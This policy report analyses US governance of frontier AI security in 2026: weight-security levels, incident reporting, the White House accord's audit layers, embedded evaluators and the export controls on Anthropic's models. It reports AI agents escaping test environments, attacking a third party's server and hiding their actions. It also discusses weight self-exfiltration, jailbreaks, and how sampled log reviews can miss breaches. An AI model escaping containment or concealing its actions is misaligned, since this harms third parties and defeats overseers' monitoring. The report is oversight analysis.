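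*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the policy institute RAND, proposes a scale for making that comparison. Each of its five security levels corresponds to a more capable type of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
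| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

The scale makes a vague promise of "strong security" easier to question. A company at SL3 may be well defended by ordinary commercial standards, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal its weights. Reaching SL5 would cost far more, and it would slow research because engineers need to work with the weights every day.

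The October practices also address the risk that a model could copy itself. They advise operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy its weights or run an unmonitored copy. Because the weights are so large, limiting outgoing traffic can make them slow to copy over the network. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 200 days. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

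Another RAND study considers who should set and enforce such requirements. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and used them to compare four approaches:

- **Standards enforced by the government** would achieve the most security, including against states, but burden companies the most.
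- **Authorisation for federal use** would bind only developers that want to sell to the government.
- **Certification by an industry body** would have weaker incentives, and probably more lenient standards.
- **Self-regulation with government help** would impose the smallest burden and achieve the least security.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies and interviews. Current US policy on weights is closest to the last approach. Officials publish advice and companies decide how much of it to follow. A developer's security therefore depends largely on how much harm it thinks a theft would do to the company, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else.

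### Reporting incidents and software flaws

Existing rules for cyber incidents assume that someone is attacking a system. In March 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the standard federal definitions do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The October practices therefore introduce the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

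"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do, for example through hidden instructions on a web page. This separates two problems with different remedies. But the victim of a break-in suffers the same damage either way, and a company may not know at first whether an attacker instructed the agent.

After a control incident, the agencies want a company to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. They also want the company to make any legally required reports, then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. It should inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the continual exchange of safety information.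 The voluntary part of the October request falls between the two because it names the recipients but doesn't require companies to tell them anything.

Incidents can be reported late because nobody notices them or because the developer waits after finding out, and a reporting deadline helps only with the second. Nobody noticed the false police tip for 72 days, so a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have made no difference during that time. A deadline would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew of the breach for more than a week before it told the Australian government.

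Others want reports that people can compare and check. The Eurasia Review article argues for a common international record of near-misses. Each entry would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the incident was contained and its effects. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

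The October practices include part of this. The agencies recommend outside auditors and ask companies to check important findings with people and with models from a different family. METR's investigators could not have met that last recommendation with GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

An agent that breaks out may also have exploited a flaw in someone else's software, and that flaw exposes the software's other users too. The US agencies ask companies to patch or report any flaw the agent exploited before restarting the agent. The clearinghouse planned under Executive Order 14409 could help pass on these reports. The agencies' request concerns recovery from an incident, but models also find flaws when nothing has gone wrong, as Astra did in OpenAI's test on Chrome.

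### From release to internal use

Most earlier US requests, including the red-teaming promise of 2023 and the 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409, concerned models being prepared for release to customers. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) summarises joint guidance on AI agents that the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued in the spring of 2026. The guidance covers the design and use of agents, and the governments were mainly concerned with agents in critical infrastructure and defence.

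In May, METR published an assessment of agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. The Hugging Face attack happened two months later, and by November the US and Australian governments had both published guidance specifically on testing.

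A review shortly before release would have come too late for the model behind most of that attack. If OpenAI had planned to give the model to trusted partners on 1 October 2026, the government's 30-day review would have begun on 1 September, seven weeks after the attack and more than three months after the behaviour first appeared. Because the model was for internal use only, there may never have been a release date to set the start of the review.

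The October practices call for a much earlier check, a structured risk assessment before a company starts a training run, test or deployment. One assessment can cover several runs. But the assessment goes to the company's own leaders, and the agencies ask to be told about a dangerous internal model only after an incident or near-miss.

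## The White House accord of September 2026

Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to let an outside auditor assess the controls on their models and report to an independent committee of directors, so a company's own leaders would not be the only people to judge its safeguards. The one-page text has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

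### Who wrote it and who signed it

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Many other executives attended the White House lunch that day but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of AMD and Palantir among them. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

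Microsoft and Amazon are the most important companies that did not sign, though both signed the voluntary White House commitments of 2023. All six signatories are American, so the accord leaves out the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

The accord seems to have started with the industry. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials had also helped shape the text. The accord is therefore better evidence of what six companies were willing to offer than of what the government would have asked for on its own.

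### The four layers

The signatories describe "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The accord does not list the evidence each layer uses, so the second column below gives the evidence such work would normally require.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Test scores, and records of what the model does during training and use | Alerts, blocked actions and reports of problems | The staff who run the controls, and the board committee |
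| Internal team | Those records, and the team's own checks of the controls | Findings on whether the controls work, and repairs | Management and the board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Whatever evidence the company provides | An independent assessment of the same controls | The company and its board committee |
| Independent committee of the board | Reports from the first three layers | Instructions to fix any remaining problems | The company, and others only if it decides to publish |

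The accord's most specific promise about hacking is in the first layer, which says that companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, and ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This clause clearly covers an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a third party's server, as happened at Hugging Face.

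It is less clear whether the clause covers a customer who tells a model to attack a bank. Only the customer intends the attack, and the accord does not specify whether the customer's or the developer's intentions count. On a narrow reading, a company could keep this promise without using classifiers or identity checks to stop malicious customers, though it would still have to monitor the model's cyber capability.

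The internal team and the external auditor both assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a company intends its classifier to catch half of all dangerous requests and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether half is enough.

### A failure passing through the layers

Suppose a developer runs 400 hacking tests in an environment that should be sealed, and in three of them a faulty gateway lets the agent reach a hospital's server. An engineer has mistakenly switched off the alarm for outside connections, so the first layer fails, and the connections are recorded only in logs that nobody is reading.

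The internal team later reviews the logs of 40 runs chosen at random. The chance that none of the three bad runs is among them is

(360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) ≈ 0.73.

The team therefore has a 73% chance of missing the problem. If it does, it reports that the controls work.

If an external auditor repeated the exercise with another random sample of 40, the two reviews together would still miss all three runs about 53% of the time. An auditor could do better by testing the alarm directly, sending a harmless message to an outside address and checking whether anyone receives an alert. This would expose the fault regardless of which logs the auditor read. The accord allows either method because, as Business Standard points out, it does not specify a single way of testing.

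If the auditor does find the dead alarm, the developer may reply that the contract covers only models in public use, not test environments. If the auditor gives way, the committee never learns about the alarm. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a similar dispute, where a developer contests a serious cybersecurity finding or pushes to narrow the assessment. She argues that the evaluator has to be able to stand by the evidence.

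If the finding reaches the committee, the directors will presumably order a repair. Careful directors would also ask what happened while the alarm was off, which would lead staff to read the other 360 logs and find the hospital in them, while less careful directors would just record the fault as fixed. Either way, the company could keep its promises under the accord without telling the hospital, a regulator or the public. The October practices recommend telling the hospital, but they are also voluntary.

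### What the signatories left open

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected to the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and the official argued that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. This is slightly too harsh, since the companies also write near the end that they "are committed to doing this". But the accord falls well short of the legal standard for CFIUS agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. An auditor could verify some of the accord, but nobody is responsible for enforcing it.

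The companies have not agreed on a common test or on what counts as failure. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the companies leave "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and propose no way to measure them. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same results, with one calling Anthropic's three breaches in 141,006 tests a failure of containment and another reporting a 99.998% success rate.

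Part of the difficulty is scientific. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings tested. A more precise accord would not have solved this problem, but it could have specified simpler things, such as how often to test an alarm.

Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls. She recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and an independent review of the auditors' work. Desai runs an audit firm that would probably gain from such rules, but her argument is sound, because a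 customer who sees only that a company "passed" cannot tell what the auditor left out.

The companies also do not have to publish audit results and face no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. No government agency takes part in any of the four layers. 444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Guardian, adds that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and appoint their own oversight committees. Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members and did not explain how it would work.

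### How the administration and the companies replied

Trump presented the lack of enforcement as a strength and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, he replied that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. His answer does not address honest mistakes, such as the misconfigured test environment behind Anthropic's breaches, though it might reassure people who suspect the companies of bad faith.

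Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, said that the accord was "a start" and that nobody meant it to be the only thing the industry would ever do. Amodei, another signatory, also called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. In the accord, the signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

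Some outside observers were also fairly positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the companies were building on measures they already took and would need months or years to work out the details. He named the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices as the main way to enforce the promises.

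Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Mehta's account is compatible with this criticism, because if the companies spend the next year working out the details, they will also be deciding how strict their auditors should be.

### The December milestones

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice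 chair, and that the group is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

CNA (2026) gives two sets of deadlines from the White House statement after the meeting:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

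The plans due in December should include a roadmap and timeline for technical controls in critical areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards to audit their controls against.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to be audited against. The White House gave no date for a first audit report, and the board meetings are only an aim. If the forum goes on to write the audit standards, the companies will be audited against standards they wrote themselves.

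The White House statement also changed the promise about hacking. In the statement, companies promise to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", whereas the word in the accord is "unintended". This may be loose drafting, but taken literally the new wording is weaker, because a developer whose agents have escaped before might well expect another escape without intending it.

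### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised closer scrutiny than the accord's audits. On 12 September Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. They can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, so they might notice that a control is missing, whereas an auditor under the accord may only check that existing controls work.

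Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

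METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

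OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

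OpenAI described these agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and praises the choice of partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge because the evaluators lack employee-level access. If so, OpenAI has still done more than the accord requires.

Evaluators also depend on what staff are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed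 to embedding outside assessors.

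## The pressure behind voluntary requests

A developer can lawfully refuse to sign the accord, to admit evaluators or to postpone a launch. Large US developers seldom refuse, partly because officials have other powers they can use against a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these powers against Anthropic, which took its two best models offline within hours. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its own best model at the government's request.

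### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

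Officials first tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, the effort lasted about a day and involved Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. The models were still online when the deadline passed.

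Lutnick's "is informed" letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, who could lawfully have kept their access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted a complete shutdown all along. That is plausible, since officials had asked for one a few hours earlier.

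Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

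### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) relates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. A senior White House official told Politico, as relayed by the privacy association IAPP, that the government turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic had failed. Officials also wanted time to strengthen the government's defences before the public got a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

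They also worried about who was already using Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, who relay that report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China could try to copy the model through distillation.

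Anthropic set out its objections on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the threat, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute with a transparent and fair process.

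Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off the global telecommunications company soon after officials asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the company, denied there was any basis for linking it to China.

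Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak, since its later tests on other models supported it and the government has published nothing to contradict them. Those tests don't settle the worry about Chinese access, because Mythos 5 lacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so a hostile user would have needed no jailbreak. But a risk from one or a few partners was a reason to cut off those partners, and Anthropic seems to have been willing to do so.

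Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. When members asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI looked at different questions before and after the letter, but the government hasn't released either assessment.

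### The two legal grounds

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern specific customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic, which cited two provisions, instead covered every foreign national in the world.

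Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

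Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This fits the concern about Chinese access, and the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave that concern a factual basis. Cutting off a Canadian accountant is much harder to justify under this provision, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person regardless of country.

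Both provisions also depend on whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Sending the weights abroad would fairly clearly be an export, because the weights are the technology. But a customer in Toronto never receives the weights, and only sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether that rule applies depends on whether letting someone use a model "releases" it.

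Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a considerable stretch, and past practice mostly supports this view:

- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.
- In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
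- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.
- In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not already have it.

The government has two decent replies. The first is that users could copy the model through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The comparison with object code weakens this reply, because the law on object code ignores the possibility of laborious copying. The second reply, which Rozenshtein offers, is better. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer containing a working exploit might itself be technology, and the user would certainly have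 received it.

Under that theory, though, only dangerous answers count as exports. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards let too many dangerous ones through, and the two sides dispute whether they do. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

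Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Such suits are hard to win because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual grounds for challenging an agency. A challenger has to show that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

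A company in Anthropic's position would find it hard to wait for a court ruling. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion, had filed to go public and was losing sales to competitors every day. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore work nearly as well as one with a strong basis, provided the company needs a settlement before a court can rule.

### What Anthropic agreed to

According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that the controls were being lifted on the basis of Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

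Anthropic published a longer list the same day. Besides early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, it promised to:

- assign technical staff to work with government testers
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and send them its threat intelligence reports before publication
- join the vulnerability clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409
- give the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research
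- help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing, so the government can't claim all of it as a concession. Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before the letter to Anthropic, leaves such cooperation to the developer. But Anthropic now risks a sanction if it stops cooperating, because Lutnick can cite a failure to keep reporting malicious activity when he restores the controls.

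When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

A person familiar with the June events told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI's next launch fits that prediction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns about its GPT-5.6 models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. On 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial exemption, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners and postponed general release, expecting the delay to last a few weeks.

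Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of partners. OpenAI writes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had told the government about their participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance, although OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. If officials could veto a name, OpenAI was in effect applying for licences under a system with no published criteria and no appeal.

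OpenAI's own rules did not require the delay. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, below its Critical threshold because in tests on Chromium and Firefox the model found bugs and parts of an exploit but never a complete one. The company said it accepted the limits as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but objected to making them the default because they keep the best tools from defenders and others. OpenAI seems to have expected that refusing would delay it longer than agreeing would.

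No one has published evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the model's public release, while OpenAI describes a request that it chose to accept. The request came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so officials may not have needed to spell out the consequences of refusing.

A short preview does give defenders a head start. TechSpot reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to look for threats before criminals and foreign governments got the model. The restrictions also ended quickly. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that even brief restrictions may make a company hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous ability it finds in its next model. Officials rely on such disclosures, especially for models that are never released outside the company.

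### Military contracts and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when Lutnick's letter arrived. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

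The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to a US company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Pentagon made the designations in March under two separate statutes. They restrict the Pentagon's own purchases and also bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

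Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case so far. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

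On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement despite the California ruling. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision, and the designation remained in force.

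The appeals court held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so it did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into its model, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would block work it considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

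The majority's reasoning could extend to cyber safeguards, although the case was not about hacking. If a military customer needed a model to write exploits and the developer refused to switch off its classifier, the Pentagon could make a similar argument. In June, one department restricted Anthropic's models because it thought a safeguard was too weak, while another was penalising the company for restrictions it thought were too strong. Their demands don't strictly conflict, because the two departments had different users in mind. A developer can satisfy both by keeping its safeguards on for the public and lifting them for the military, but the government then decides who gets the unrestricted model.

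Contracts give governments strong influence only over companies that want them, and some proposals would use that influence to secure safety reviews. The designation also puts pressure on businesses that have no dispute with the Pentagon, since a defence contractor may have to remove Claude from its work or risk losing its contract.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that do not sell to the government. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The Cato Institute describes the inquiry more narrowly, as an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC does not appear to have announced any charges.

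Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do. If a company advertised a classifier and then left it off for a month, its claim would probably meet both conditions, even though no law required the classifier.

The FTC has applied the theory to voluntary pledges before. Under the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, US companies could voluntarily certify that they handled Europeans' data according to certain principles, and the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. It also reached a settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A first violation of Section 5 usually brings an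 order but no fine, so the largest penalties come later, if at all.

The theory works less well for most AI pledges, since a promise about the future is not false just because the company later fails to keep it. The FTC would have to show that the company misled people, for example by continuing to advertise a practice it had dropped. Vague wording would also make a broken promise harder to prove. The White House accord's language about hacking "in unintended ways" would be hard to hold a signatory to, but an investigator could test Anthropic's statement that a classifier blocks a technique in over 99% of cases. Companies therefore take on more legal risk by making precise promises than vague ones, which is the opposite of what a government would want.

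A deception claim also fits poorly when the victim was never a customer. The harm OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face did not depend on what OpenAI had told ChatGPT's buyers. The FTC might do better there with its separate power over unfair practices, which does not require a broken pledge. That power covers substantial injuries that people cannot reasonably avoid and that are not outweighed by benefits.

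The Cato Institute has a different concern about this power. Because the FTC also intends to pursue AI companies for ideological bias it considers deceptive, it can investigate a developer's safeguards and its politics at the same time, which can make the company cautious about both.

### The limits on jawboning

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party, backed by an explicit or implied threat. Officials may criticise a company, ask for favours and argue as forcefully as they like, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court has explained the difference between persuasion and threats in two main cases.

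In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent notices to a wholesaler listing books and magazines it found objectionable. The notices thanked the wholesaler in advance for cooperating and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done, and he stopped selling the titles. The commission had no power to punish anyone and argued that it had only given advice. The Supreme Court considered the practical effect of the commission's actions and ruled that the system was unconstitutional censorship.

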